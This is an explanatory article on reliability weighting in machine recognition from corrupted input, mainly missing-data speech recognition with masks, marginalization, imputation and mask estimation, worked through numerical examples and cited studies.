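# Weighting evidence by reliability and abstaining when machine-learning inputs are corrupted

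## What it means to weight evidence by reliability

Reliability weighting is a way to make decisions from damaged input. A system estimates how reliable each part of the input is, gives less weight to the doubtful parts, and gives no answer when too little reliable input remains. Speech engineers developed an early version in the 1990s for recognizers used in noisy places, and speech recognition is still the easiest example to understand.

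Suppose someone says "five" into a phone while a door slams behind them. A speech recognizer usually begins by turning the sound into a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency in which each cell holds the energy in a narrow frequency band over about a hundredth of a second. In some cells, most of the energy comes from the slam. In others, the voice is much louder than the slam, so the energy is almost the same as it would have been in a quiet room.

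The "almost exactly" comes from arithmetic. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise. Engineers usually give it in decibels, where 0 dB means equal power, 10 dB means ten times as much speech as noise, and 20 dB means a hundred times as much. Recognizers typically store the energy of a cell on a compressed scale such as the logarithm. If the voice puts 100 units of energy into a cell and the door adds 1, the total of 101 is only 0.04 dB above the value for the voice alone. If the two numbers are swapped, the total is just as close to the value for the door alone. So the value stored in each cell is approximately that of the louder sound.

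Josifovski (2002), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition with Missing and Unreliable Data*, mixed the spoken digits "1159" with factory noise at 0 dB, so that speech and noise were equally loud on average. He then kept only the cells in which the speech had nearly six times the power of the noise. In those cells, the clean and noisy recordings were almost indistinguishable. A map that labels each cell reliable or unreliable is called a mask. A binary mask labels each cell 1 (reliable) or 0 (unreliable), and a soft mask gives each cell a probability of being reliable. Josifovski's mask is called an oracle mask because he computed it by comparing the noisy recording with the clean speech, which is not available outside the laboratory.

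### From cells to words

To choose a word, a recognizer combines two quantities. The prior is how probable a word was before any sound arrived. The likelihood is how probable the observed sound would be if that word had been spoken. Multiply the two for every candidate, rescale the results so that they sum to one, and the outcome is the posterior, the probability of each word given the sound:

P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word)

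A hidden Markov model, the standard speech recognizer of the 1990s, represents each word or speech sound as a chain of states. Each state has a probability distribution over short slices of the spectrogram. The recognizer cuts the incoming sound into slices and computes the likelihood of each slice under the states. It then combines these likelihoods with the probabilities of moving between states to find the most probable path for the whole sequence, and outputs the words along that path.

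With complete data, the best decision is the class with the highest posterior probability. Morris, Cooke and Green (1998) point out in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Data Classification* that the recognizer cannot evaluate this posterior directly when part of the data is missing, because the input no longer has an exact value.

Suppose the slam covers both consonants of "five" and leaves only the vowel, which "nine" shares. A recognizer that uses only the uncovered cells will assign the two words about equal likelihoods, and if all ten digits had the same prior, each of the two will have a posterior near one half. This is correct, because the remaining sound doesn't distinguish them. A recognizer that treats the slam as speech will try to match the noise to a consonant, and may confidently choose a third digit. The prior also matters. If the caller is choosing from a menu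 with only options one to five, the posterior of "five" rises to nearly one, even though the sound is no clearer.

### Missing, corrupted and conflicting input

Input can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

Sometimes part of the input is missing, as when a telephone line passes only part of the speech spectrum. *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability* (Lippmann and Carlson, 1997) reports that people readily understand speech with everything above 3 kHz or everything below 1 kHz removed, while recognizers trained on the full band degraded dramatically. A recognizer that treats an empty band as silence counts it as evidence against every word that should have energy there. It should instead leave the band out of the calculation. Such gaps are often easy to detect, because the output of a dead channel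 or an unplugged sensor tends to be recognizable.

The door slam is a case of corrupted input, in which a value is present but distorted. The system has to find out which values are bad, and they may look ordinary. But a bad value can still carry some information. *Robust Speech Recognition with Missing Data*, by the University of Sheffield's speech and hearing group (SpandH), explains that the energy of the speech in a cell cannot exceed the energy of the whole mixture. A cell with little energy therefore rules out any word that needs a lot there, whatever made the noise.

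Conflicting input is present and clear but points to a different answer from other inputs. In an old experiment on vision, people grasped a square while looking at it through a distorting lens that made it appear rectangular. Both touch and vision were clear, and people perceived almost exactly the shape they saw, even though it was wrong. Estimating noise would not have caught the error, because noise is scatter and the lens produced a steady distortion. Averaging the two shapes would not have helped much either, since the result would match neither what people felt nor what they saw. A system with conflicting inputs should report the disagreement unless it has some reason to think that a particular source is wrong.

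A source's reliability therefore has to mean how far its observed value can be trusted to reflect what the system is trying to recognize, not just how free it is from noise. A source is anything that supplies evidence separately, such as a frequency channel, a sensor, or a whole modality (a kind of input, such as audio or video).

### The four steps

The whole task comes in an order, and each step depends on the one before.

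1. Estimate the reliability of each source. The system usually has to do this from the same damaged input that it is trying to interpret.
2. Use the estimate in the computation. A recognizer can integrate over the unreliable values (marginalization) or fill them in with guesses (imputation). A system with several sensors can give each one a reliability weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the combined result.
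3. Decide whether to answer. Abstention means declining, or handing the decision to a person or a fallback. Its price is lower coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and its purpose is lower selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A threshold on confidence gives the error rate that a designer intended only if the confidence has good calibration, which is to say that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.
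4. Test the result on damaged inputs. The hope is for graceful degradation: performance falls gradually as the inputs worsen and never drops below what the sound inputs would achieve alone. The opposite is catastrophic fusion, in which the combined system does worse than one of its own sources would have done by itself.

A mistake in the first step carries through to the second, even if the second step's calculation is exact. If the mask marks the door slam as speech, the second step uses the sound of the door as evidence of what was said.

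A system can combine two sources in the second step if it knows only their relative reliability, that is, which one is better and by how much. In the third step, it must also know their absolute reliability to decide whether either one is good enough to answer from. Suppose two sensors have errors with variances of 1 and 4. Weighting them in proportion to precision, which is one divided by the variance, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If fog then multiplies both variances by 100, the variance of the combined estimate rises from 0.8 to 80, but the weights stay the same, so the fog can't be detected from the weights alone.

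Posteriors have the same problem, because they also sum to one. If a digit recognizer receives only the slam, with no speech, the sound might have a likelihood of 10⁻⁴⁰ under "six" and 10⁻⁴⁴ under each of the other nine digits. Every digit fits the sound very poorly, yet with equal priors the posterior of "six" is above 0.999. To abstain here, the system needs information that the rescaling discarded, such as how poorly the best word fits or how many cells the mask kept.

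### Sheffield, 1994

The method began with a comparison between machines and human listeners. Speech recognizers of the early 1990s lost accuracy quickly in modest steady noise. Most of the available remedies relied on prior knowledge of the noise, such as an assumption that its spectrum was stable or a trained model of it. Listeners without such knowledge can follow a voice even when the noise has more energy than the speech, or when a door slams unexpectedly.

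In *Handling missing data in speech recognition*, Cooke, Green and Crawford (1994) adapted the hidden Markov model to recognize speech from incomplete evidence, without first filling in the gaps. Their earlier work had used principles of auditory grouping to separate the evidence for one voice from a mixture of sounds. The result always had gaps where other sounds dominated, and they called it "occluded" speech, by analogy with an object partly hidden behind another. They reported that more than half of the observed values could be hidden without appreciable loss.

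In a companion paper of the same year, *Learning to Recognise Speech from Partial Descriptions*, Cooke, Crawford and Green trained a small neural network to assign slices of one Japanese speaker's voice to 27 speech sounds, and deleted up to 90% of the values at random. Accuracy barely dropped when the deletions came during training and held up well when they came during recognition, but it was low even with nothing deleted, which shows how early this work was. Random deletion is also easier to handle than the noise of a door, which removes whole neighboring regions at once. Knowing that real gaps would not be random, they also tried keeping only the values near the peaks of the spectrum, about 15% of the total. Accuracy was better than when the same amount was deleted at random. This is encouraging, because speech is loudest at the peaks and so most likely to survive the noise there.

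Later work supports the premise about listeners. *A glimpsing model of speech perception in noise* tested how well a recognizer adapted to partial input identified consonants under twelve kinds of masking noise, and compared its results with people's. The share of the time-frequency grid in which speech was clearly stronger than the noise predicted well how much people understood. This fits the idea that listeners rely on these regions, or "glimpses", although good prediction alone doesn't show that they do.

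Machines no longer always do worse than people at recognizing speech in noise. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people transcribe noisy English sentences at signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 dB. The people averaged 85.6% word accuracy, while two recent neural recognizers, Parakeet and Whisper Large v3 Turbo, reached 95.0% and 94.1%. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the recognizers' accuracy to large-scale training on noisy speech and built-in language modeling. QuartzNet, a compact network without those advantages, scored 58.2%.

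People and machines still differ in what they do when the evidence is insufficient. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared British listeners with Whisper and an older recognizer, wav2vec 2.0. According to the University of Zurich's UZH News, the listeners tended to write down fragments of a sentence and leave out the rest, which amounts to abstaining on part of the input. Whisper was more likely to produce a full grammatical sentence with completely wrong information in the gaps. Like the recognizer with the five-option menu, it used a strong prior to fill in what was missing from the sound. This usually helps, and it probably accounts for some of the 94%. When the guess is wrong, though, readers can't tell from a fluent transcript which words came from the sound.

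### Sight, touch and precision

The work on listeners shows that people can recognize speech from partial evidence, but not that they weight evidence by how reliable it is. The best-known experiment on such weighting is Ernst and Banks (2002), which tested sight and touch.

Ernst and Banks asked four people to judge the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. People saw the ridge as dots in a stereoscopic display and felt it between finger and thumb through devices that simulated a solid surface. Ernst and Banks made the ridge harder to see by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise. They first measured each sense alone. People could detect a difference of about 8.5% of the height by touch, 4% by sight with a clean display, and 20% by sight with the noisiest display.

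These thresholds alone imply that a person who weights by precision should reduce the weight of sight from about 0.82 with the clean display to about 0.15 with the noisiest. Ernst and Banks tested this by making the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and checking which height people reported. With the clean display, the answers were close to the seen height, and as the noise increased they moved toward the felt height, much as predicted. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and each ridge was presented for one second, so people must have set the weights within that second, and they did so without being told whether their answers were right.

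The same data show the difference between relative and absolute reliability. As the display got worse, weight shifted from sight to touch, and the two weights still summed to one. But relying more on touch could not make up for the lost visual information, so the smallest height difference that people could detect with both senses grew. The predicted value roughly doubled, from 3.6% of the height to 7.8%, and the measured values followed it closely.

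Ernst and Banks add that a brain could weight sight and touch this way without calculating any variances. If one population of neurons responds to the seen height and another to the felt height, a noisy view spreads out the first response. Multiplying the two responses point by point then gives a peak nearer the felt height.

The experiment had only four observers, and its conditions favored combining the senses. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the near-optimal results came from experiments in which the seen and felt objects coincided in space. The disagreements between sight and touch were also small, never above 11%, and none of the observers noticed them. The result therefore applies to corrupted input but provides little evidence about conflicting input. Ernst and Banks expected that a larger discrepancy might lead people to discount one sense entirely. The weights would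 then depend on how far the sources disagree as well as on how noisy each one is.

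## Recognizing speech from the reliable part of the signal

The people in the ridge experiment gave a noisy view less weight but kept using it. Early speech recognizers for noisy places were cruder and either counted a cell of the spectrogram as evidence or didn't. A correct mask, which marks the cells that count, is hard to get in practice. Even with one, the recognizer has to match slices full of holes against models of complete slices of clean speech. It can leave the holes out of the calculation, fill them with estimates, or let the doubtful values count a little. This choice can change the odds between two words by a factor of more than a hundred, as an example with three numbers shows.

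### Leaving the unreliable channels out

Call the energies in one slice of the spectrogram x, with one value xᵢ for each frequency channel, and let C be a class, which in a hidden Markov model is a single state. The usual model of a class in the 1990s was a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x | C) = Σₖ P(k | C) × Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μᵢₖ, σ²ᵢₖ)

Here N(xᵢ; μ, σ²) is the height at xᵢ of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each component k can describe a different way of producing the same sound, such as a higher or a deeper voice. Within a component, the formula multiplies the channels' densities together, which treats the channels as independent (a diagonal covariance). The mixture can still represent links between channels, since a high value in one channel may make a component with a high mean in another channel more likely.

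The mask splits x into a reliable part xᵣ and an unreliable part xᵤ. Marginalization removes the unreliable part by adding up the likelihood over every value that it might have had:

p(xᵣ | C) = ∫ p(xᵣ, xᵤ | C) dxᵤ

With the mixture above, this breaks up into a separate integral for each unreliable channel in each component, and each integral covers a whole bell curve. The area under a bell curve is 1, so all these integrals drop out:

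p(xᵣ | C) = Σₖ P(k | C) × Π N(xᵢ; μᵢₖ, σ²ᵢₖ), with the product over reliable channels only

The recognizer does its normal calculation but skips the unreliable channels. It needs no new training, and the mask can change with every slice, a hundred times a second. The calculation takes little compute only because the covariance matrix is diagonal. Josifovski points out that if the model included the covariance between every pair of channels, the recognizer would have to invert a new matrix for every state in every slice.

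In a simple example, a recognizer chooses between two classes, A and B, using the energies in three spectrogram channels. Clean speech from class A has average energies of (6, 2, 5), and clean speech from class B has average energies of (3, 5, 5). Every channel has a variance of 1, and the classes have equal priors. A speaker produces an A with exactly the average energies, but noise raises the energy in channel 2 from 2 to 6, so the recognizer receives (6, 6, 5).

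With equal variances, the likelihood of a class is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d² is the sum of squared differences between the observed and expected energies. The sum is 0 + 16 + 0 = 16 for A and 9 + 1 + 0 = 10 for B. The odds favor B by exp(3), or about 20 to 1, so the recognizer wrongly chooses B with a posterior probability of 95%. If it drops channel 2, the sums fall to 0 for A and 9 for B, and the odds favor A by exp(4.5), or about 90 to 1. Channel 3 has no influence in either case, because its expected energy is 5 for both classes.

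### Using the noisy value as a ceiling

Dropping channel 2 throws away something useful. The 6 observed there doesn't give the energy of the speech, but it does set a ceiling on it, since noise only adds energy. Bounded marginalization therefore integrates only up to the observed value oᵢ. Each unreliable channel then contributes the share of the bell curve that lies below the ceiling, where it previously contributed 1:

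∫ N(x; μ, σ²) dx from −∞ to oᵢ = Φ((oᵢ − μ)/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A class whose expected energy exceeds the ceiling gets a small fraction, which lowers its score relative to other classes. Josifovski calls this counterevidence and credits Holmes and Sedgwick with an early version of the technique in 1986.

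In the example, A's bell curve for channel 2 is centered at 2, and nearly all of it lies below 6. B's is centered at 5, and 84% of it lies below 6. Dividing 90 by 0.84 raises the odds for A to about 107 to 1.

The gain is small because most speech from B would fall below 6 anyway. If the noise had filled channel 2 only to a level of 3, just 2% of B's curve would lie below that level, and the odds would be about 3,300 to 1. If the noise had reached 10, nearly all of both curves would lie below it, and the odds would return to 90 to 1. So the bound is most informative when the total energy is low.

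Josifovski also tried a lower limit of zero, since energy can't be negative. In the example, this reduces the odds slightly, to about 105 to 1, because 2% of the area under A's bell curve lies below zero. He considers this defect of the bell curve as a model of energy negligible in most cases.

The mixture's energy is only an approximate ceiling on the energy of the speech in it. Sound waves that are out of step partly cancel, so the mixture can have less energy than the speech alone. Hartmann, Narayanan and colleagues (2013) note in *A Direct Masking Approach to Robust ASR* that researchers in this field commonly ignore this effect.

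In practice, the method depends on the bound. When the mask keeps nothing in a slice, as happens in the pauses between words, plain marginalization skips every channel and gives every class a likelihood of exactly 1, so silence fits no better than "seven". Josifovski found that his recognizer inserted random digits in such slices. At moderate and high signal-to-noise ratios, it did worse than spectral subtraction, an older method that estimates the noise spectrum and subtracts it.

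Better masks didn't help. Even with an oracle mask that kept only the cleanest cells, the accuracy of plain marginalization dropped sharply between clean speech and 20 dB, although the labels were correct and the integral was exact. With the bound, a slice with little total energy is evidence against every digit that should be loud, so the recognizer chooses silence. This largely stopped the insertions and improved accuracy at all noise levels.

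### Filling in the gaps

Imputation replaces each unreliable value with an estimate, and recognition then continues as if nothing were missing. The estimate can come from each class separately or from a general model of speech.

State-based imputation makes a separate estimate for every state of the hidden Markov model. The recognizer assumes that the speaker was in a given state, fills the gaps with the values expected in that state, and scores the completed slice under the same state. In the example, it fills channel 2 with a 2 for A and a 5 for B. Each value fits its own class perfectly, so channel 2 favors neither class and the odds are again 90 to 1.

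They cancel only because the variances are equal. A narrow bell curve is taller at its peak than a wide one. If B had half A's standard deviation in channel 2, B's match with its own guess would count twice as much as A's, and the odds for A would fall to 45 to 1, although nobody had observed anything in that channel. Marginalization avoids this because the area under the curve is 1 whatever its width.

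Choosing a single value is also awkward when the speech could plausibly have been either loud or quiet. In Josifovski's example, a mixture has one component centered on 3 with a weight of 0.4 and another centered on 7 with a weight of 0.6. The mean is 5.4, between the peaks, where speech almost never falls. His bounded version therefore used the highest peak among the values the ceiling allowed.

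Cluster-based imputation makes one estimate for all classes. The version that Hartmann and colleagues tested uses 1,024 Gaussians trained on clean speech. It weights the Gaussians by how well they fit the reliable channels, averages their expected values for the missing channels, and keeps the observed value if the estimate exceeds it.

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two clusters, which coincide with A and B. Given channels 1 and 3, cluster A gets a weight of about 0.99, and the estimate for channel 2 is 2.03. The recognizer receives (6, 2.03, 5) and treats all three numbers as measurements, so the odds for A rise to more than 7,000 to 1.

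No new evidence justifies this. The 2.03 came almost entirely from channel 1, which already favored A, so the recognizer counted channel 1's evidence twice. Here the error only inflates confidence in the correct answer. But if the reliable channels had weakly favored the wrong class, imputation would have inflated confidence in that class, and a system that abstains when its confidence is low would have been more likely to give the wrong answer.

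Imputation nevertheless has a large practical advantage because it produces a complete spectrogram, which any recognizer can use, including one that its user can't modify. Marginalization requires access to the model of each class, and that model must give the probability of the sound. A neural network trained to map a complete sound directly to a class has no bell curves to integrate. Josifovski describes how researchers who used such networks split the spectrum into a few bands and trained a separate network for every combination of usable bands. Seven bands already require about 128 networks, and the researchers rarely used more than seven.

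In his own experiments, marginalization usually recognized digits more accurately than imputation. Marginalization worked better with a strict mask that kept a few reliable cells, while imputation worked better with a looser one, because it is hard to reconstruct most of a slice from a small part of it. Someone who needs both the words and a repaired recording can use marginalization to find the most probable path, then use imputation to fill the gaps from the states along that path.

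### Letting doubtful values count a little

A binary mask forces a decision about every cell, including those in which speech and noise are about equally loud. A soft mask instead gives a probability w that speech dominates the cell. Barker, Green and Cooke, in *Linking Auditory Scene Analysis and Robust ASR by Missing Data Techniques*, compute the contribution of each channel as a weighted sum of the two likelihoods that a binary mask would choose between:

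w × N(oᵢ; μ, σ²) + (1 − w) × (1/oᵢ) × ∫ N(x; μ, σ²) dx from 0 to oᵢ

The term with w treats the observed value as speech. The other term treats it as a ceiling, as in bounded marginalization.

Dividing by oᵢ gives the terms the same units. The height of a bell curve depends on the units of energy, while the area under it is a pure number, so adding the two directly would make the result depend on the choice of units. Dividing the area by oᵢ, the width of the interval, turns it into an average height. With a binary mask the division makes no difference, since it affects every class equally.

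If w = 0.5 in channel 2 of the example, A is favored by about 38 to 1. At w = 0.9, meaning a 90% chance that the 6 is speech, A is still favored by about 6 to 1. Under A, a 6 in that channel is four standard deviations from the mean, so a recognizer that treated it as certain to be speech would almost rule A out. The soft mask leaves a 10% chance that the 6 is noise, which keeps a single bad value from outweighing the rest of the evidence.

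In principle, the recognizer should add up the likelihood over every possible binary mask, weighting each by its probability. Barker and colleagues used 32 channels, so there are about four billion masks for each slice. If the channels are independent within each component and the mask's labels are independent of one another, this sum exactly equals a product of 32 small sums like the one above. Real noise covers whole patches of neighboring cells, so the labels are not independent and the product is a fast approximation.

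Uncertainty decoding expresses doubt in a different way. Suppose that a noise-removal program delivers an estimate x̂ of the clean energy and also the variance s² of its error. If the error is independent of the speech and follows a bell curve, integrating over the true energy gives

∫ N(x; μ, σ²) × N(x̂; x, s²) dx = N(x̂; μ, σ² + s²)

The recognizer adds the variance of the error to the variance of the model. An unreliable channel gets a wider, flatter curve, so all classes fit it about equally well.

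Suppose the program estimates the speech in channel 2 as 4, with an error variance of 3. If the recognizer took the 4 as exact, it would favor A by only 20 to 1, because 4 is nearer to B's 5 than to A's 2. Adding the error variance raises the odds to 62 to 1. As the variance grows without limit, the estimate becomes worthless and the odds approach 90 to 1, the same as under marginalization, which drops the channel.

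The formula needs an accurate s² for each cell. If s² is too small, the recognizer relies too heavily on a bad estimate, and if it is too large, the recognizer makes too little use of a good one. The formula also doesn't fully correct the double counting in cluster-based imputation, because it assumes that the estimate's error is independent, but the estimate came from the other channels. If the recognizer adds the variance of the 2.03 that the clusters produced, the odds fall from over 7,000 to 1 to about 730 to 1, still eight times what the evidence supports.

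### Results on noisy speech

Removing data at random makes the methods look better than they are. In *Missing data techniques for robust speech recognition*, Cooke, Morris and Green (1997) tested a recognizer on Resource Management, a task with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. It still performed well when they removed up to 80% of the frequency channels at random, but its performance fell rapidly when they deleted data in patterns closer to those of real noise. Neighboring channels carry much the same information, so when one is deleted at random, a near copy often remains next to it, whereas a noise such as a door slam removes both. In a smaller experiment on vowels in the same study, methods based on marginalization generally did better than reconstruction.

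Much of the later work used TIDigits, a collection of recordings of people reading strings of one to seven digits. The Sheffield researchers used these recordings in their main paper on the method, published in 2001. According to Hartmann and colleagues, bounded marginalization was the best of the variants described in that paper. Josifovski, a member of the Sheffield team, gives a fuller account in his thesis. He trained the models only on clean speech and tested them on 240 strings mixed with either steady helicopter noise or unsteady factory noise. Recognizing the digits was harder in factory noise throughout.

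He got his best results by adding the rate of change of each channel to the energies. This helps recognition but reduces the usable data, since he counted a rate as reliable only if all the neighboring values used to compute it were reliable. Reliable cells tend to occur in blocks, which limited the loss. With oracle masks, accuracy was still around 90% at −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech, but it was much lower with masks he estimated from the noisy recording.

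Aurora 2 uses the same digits at telephone bandwidth, with eight kinds of everyday noise such as trains, restaurants and streets. The benchmark comes with two standard recognizers, one trained on clean speech and the other on noisy speech. With masks estimated from the recording, Josifovski's clean-trained system did better than the standard recognizer trained on clean speech in every condition, but worse than the one trained on noisy speech. He then trained his models on noisy speech too, and used a soft mask with a noise estimate that adapted over time. This system matched the noise-trained standard recognizer at high signal-to-noise ratios and did better at low ones.

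Barker and colleagues give the clearest figures on soft masks, from the half of the Aurora 2 test that uses four of the noises. At 10 dB, a standard recognizer trained on clean speech got more than 30% of the words wrong. Bounded marginalization with a binary mask reduced the error rate to about 17%, and a soft mask reduced it to 10%, without any loss on clean speech. Both masks used the same noise estimate, the average of the first ten slices of each recording. To guard against errors in that estimate, the binary mask had to reject any cell where the speech was less than 7 dB above the noise. The soft mask could admit many of these cells at reduced weight, and Barker and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra speech this recovered.

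The noise-trained standard recognizer still did better than the soft mask. Barker and colleagues object that it had trained on the same four noises used in the test and would do badly on others. Josifovski's thesis, from the same laboratory a year later, cites results that weaken this objection. Hirsch and Pearce, who created Aurora 2, found that noise-trained recognizers did almost as well on four new noises as on the four they had trained on. Large-scale training on noise also enabled recent recognizers to outperform people on noisy sentences without an explicit mask.

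The mask approach has another limit: even an oracle mask can't correct for a different microphone or telephone line. Either one changes the balance between high and low frequencies, which corrupts every cell and leaves no clean region to select. When Josifovski ran a limited test on recordings filtered in this way, his system did poorly even with oracle masks and little noise, because the energy was distributed across channels differently than in his models.

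### Spectral and cepstral features

Marginalization also restricts how the recognizer can represent sound. Most recognizers of the period transformed each slice of the spectrogram into about a dozen cepstral coefficients, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum. The first few capture broad features, such as whether there is more energy at low or high frequencies, and the later ones capture finer detail. The channels of a spectrogram rise and fall together, but the coefficients are nearly uncorrelated, so they suit models that treat their inputs as independent.

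Each coefficient is a weighted sum over all the channels, so noise in one channel corrupts every coefficient and leaves none that a mask could mark as reliable. A recognizer that marginalizes therefore has to use the spectrogram and accept lower accuracy on clean speech.

The loss is tolerable on digits but grows with the vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues also worked with Aurora 4, which has sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and six kinds of noise at 5 to 15 dB. They didn't run marginalization on it. Their best spectral features did worse on clean speech than ordinary cepstral features did with any of the six kinds of noise, so even handling the missing cells perfectly would have left the system less accurate than a recognizer that ignored the noise.

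Imputation avoids this restriction because the system can fill in the spectrogram first and compute the cepstral coefficients afterward. For this reason, reconstruction became the standard method for larger vocabularies.

### Skipping the repair

Hartmann and colleagues then asked whether the reconstruction helped. They tried the simplest use of a mask, which they call direct masking. The system sets the unreliable cells to zero, computes cepstral coefficients from what is left, and runs an ordinary recognizer on them.

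By the reasoning behind marginalization, direct masking should fail. Suppose the speaker in the three-channel example produces a typical B, (3, 5, 5), and noise raises channel 2 to 7. Marginalization favors B by 90 to 1. Direct masking sets channel 2 to zero, so the recognizer receives (3, 0, 5) and favors A by 400 to 1, because A typically has little energy in that channel and B has a lot. Hartmann and colleagues found only one earlier study that had tried direct masking. It used spectral features, and direct masking did significantly worse than every other approach. They suspect that later researchers either considered the question settled or got poor results and didn't publish them.

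With cepstral features, by contrast, direct masking did about as well as reconstruction on the full TIDigits test set of 8,700 recordings, with oracle masks and noise from a car, a factory or a crowd of voices. Reconstruction was often slightly ahead when the masks used frequency channels spaced like those of the ear. Direct masking was ahead in crowd and factory noise at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios, probably because so few cells remained to reconstruct from. Marginalization did clearly worse than the other two methods with an ordinary spectrogram but was comparable in many conditions with the ear-like channels. On Aurora 4, direct masking beat reconstruction in all six types of noise.

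Hartmann and colleagues trace the earlier failures to the omission of variance normalization, which rescales each coefficient so that it has the same variance in every recording. When they left this step out on TIDigits, direct masking did worse than no mask, but it worked remarkably well when they put the step back.

They explain that noise fills the quiet parts of the spectrum, so the coefficients vary less than they do in clean speech. Setting cells to zero creates deeper dips in the spectrum than any in real speech, so the coefficients vary too much. The masked values still have a roughly linear relationship to the clean ones, but the slope is too steep, and dividing by the standard deviation corrects it. Normalization therefore removes much of the damage that the zeros cause, without estimating what was in the cells.

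This doesn't show that missing-data theory is wrong, because the comparison with marginalization is also a comparison of normalized cepstral features with spectral ones. It therefore tests the features as much as the treatment of missing cells. The reconstruction method was also simple, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. When they filled the gaps with the true energies of the clean speech, accuracy on Aurora 4 was well above that of direct masking, so a better reconstruction method could still outperform masking. Normalization also helped without a mask. On digits, it made the recognizer so robust that masking brought a significant benefit only at low signal-to-noise ratios. Some of the improvement that earlier papers credited to repairing the spectrogram may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

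Direct masking also discards information that a later stage might need. After the zeroing and rescaling, the recognizer receives a complete set of coefficients, with no record of whether the mask kept most of the slice or almost none of it.

The results with imperfect masks are the most useful for building a system. Hartmann and colleagues flipped cells of the oracle masks at random until the energy in the mislabeled cells reached a given share of the energy of the speech. Reconstruction overtook direct masking at about 10%, but by then neither did much better than a recognizer with no mask. With masks estimated from the noisy recordings, the two methods gave the same modest improvement, and direct masking worked best when it halved the doubtful cells instead of setting them to zero. Hartmann and colleagues calculate that a small reduction in mask errors would improve accuracy more than replacing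 direct masking with a perfect reconstruction. A decade earlier, Josifovski compared his oracle masks with his estimated ones and similarly concluded that the main weakness was in finding the speech rather than modeling it.

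## Estimating which parts of a signal are reliable

A mask depends on how loud the speech and the noise are in each cell, but the recording contains only their mixture. Every method of estimating a mask therefore relies on an assumption about the noise or about speech, and mislabels cells when that assumption is false.

### Estimating the noise

The oldest methods assume that the noise is stationary, meaning that its average energy in each channel doesn't change over time. They average each channel's energy over about the first tenth of a second of the recording, before the speaker starts, and use the result, N, as that channel's noise level throughout. If a cell has energy Y, its estimated speech energy is Y − N, and its estimated local signal-to-noise ratio is (Y − N)/N.

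The negative-energy criterion is the most lenient way to use these estimates. Speech can't have negative energy, so the system marks a cell unreliable if Y − N is below zero and keeps all the others. A stricter system sets a threshold on the ratio of Y − N to N. With a threshold of 0 dB, it keeps a cell only if Y is more than twice N, and with a threshold of 7 dB, only if Y is more than about six times N. All these rules compare Y with a multiple of N. *Mask Estimation For Missing Data Recognition Using Background Noise Sniffing* (Demange, Cerisara and Haton, 2006) credits a thesis by Philippe Renevey with showing that the negative-energy and ratio approaches are equivalent.

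The threshold matters because even stationary noise fluctuates around its average. In a very narrow band of random hiss, the energy follows an exponential distribution, so a cell that contains only noise exceeds the average noise energy N about 37% of the time. The negative-energy criterion would accept those cells as speech. A 0 dB threshold would accept 14% of the noise cells and a 7 dB threshold only 0.2%, but stricter thresholds also discard more quiet speech.

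No threshold helps if the noise estimate N is wrong. For example, if N is measured only at the start and a door slams in the middle of a word, the energy rises far above N and the system marks the slam as unusually clear speech.

Seltzer, Raj and Stern (2004), in *A Bayesian classifier for spectrographic mask estimation for missing feature speech recognition*, show how much depends on this assumption. They filled in the unreliable cells by cluster-based imputation, using either oracle masks or masks based on a noise estimate, and plotted recognition accuracy at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 25 dB. In white noise, a steady hiss, the noise-based masks made recognition considerably more accurate than it was with no compensation. In music, whose energy changes from note to note, the same kind of mask made it slightly less accurate. Oracle masks helped greatly in both cases, so the failure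 in music came from the noise-based masks and not from the imputation method.

### Looking for speech

Seltzer and colleagues argue that speech is easier to model than noise, because speech stays much the same while the kinds of noise a recognizer might encounter are almost unlimited. They measured several properties of each cell that tend to change when any kind of noise is added to speech.

The comb filter ratio uses the pitch of the voice. In a vowel, the vocal cords open and close at a regular rate, and nearly all the energy falls at multiples of that rate. A voice with a pitch of 100 Hz has energy at 100, 200 and 300 Hz and little in between, whereas most noise fills the gaps too. The system first estimates the pitch, then applies a comb filter, which passes energy near the multiples of the pitch, and a second comb shifted by half the pitch, which passes energy near 50, 150 and 250 Hz.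 The comb filter ratio compares the two outputs:

CFR = 10 log₁₀ (energy through the comb / energy through the shifted comb)

A high ratio suggests clean speech. In an example that Seltzer and colleagues plotted, the average ratio rose with the signal-to-noise ratio, and the curves for white noise and music were similar.

Another feature, the autocorrelation peak ratio, measures how well the sound matches a delayed copy of itself. A perfectly regular wave matches itself as well after one pitch period as with no delay, so its ratio is 1. Noise lowers the ratio because it doesn't repeat at the voice's pitch period. A third feature, flatness, doesn't depend on pitch. It is the variance of the energy in the surrounding cells. This variance falls when noise fills the valleys of the spectrum. The full set of seven features includes the old noise-based estimate, so that it can influence the label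 without deciding it alone.

To combine the features, Seltzer and colleagues labeled each cell in noisy recordings as reliable or corrupted by its true signal-to-noise ratio, which they knew because they also had the clean speech. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of each class. For a new cell, Bayes' rule turns the two likelihoods into a probability that the cell is reliable, which a soft mask can use directly. Researchers at Sheffield had made soft masks by passing the estimated signal-to-noise ratio through an S-shaped curve. Seltzer and colleagues object that this produces a rescaled ratio, not a probability. The curve also needs tuning, and they got better results with a slope of 0.5 than with the 3.0 that the Sheffield researchers had reported as optimal.

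The classifier's masks gave higher accuracy than noise-based masks in white noise, factory noise and music, both with imputation and with soft bounded marginalization. When Seltzer and colleagues trained the classifier only on white noise and tested it on factory noise and music, accuracy with imputation was almost unchanged. Accuracy with marginalization fell somewhat but was still higher than with the noise-based masks. This is good evidence that the features describe speech rather than one particular noise.

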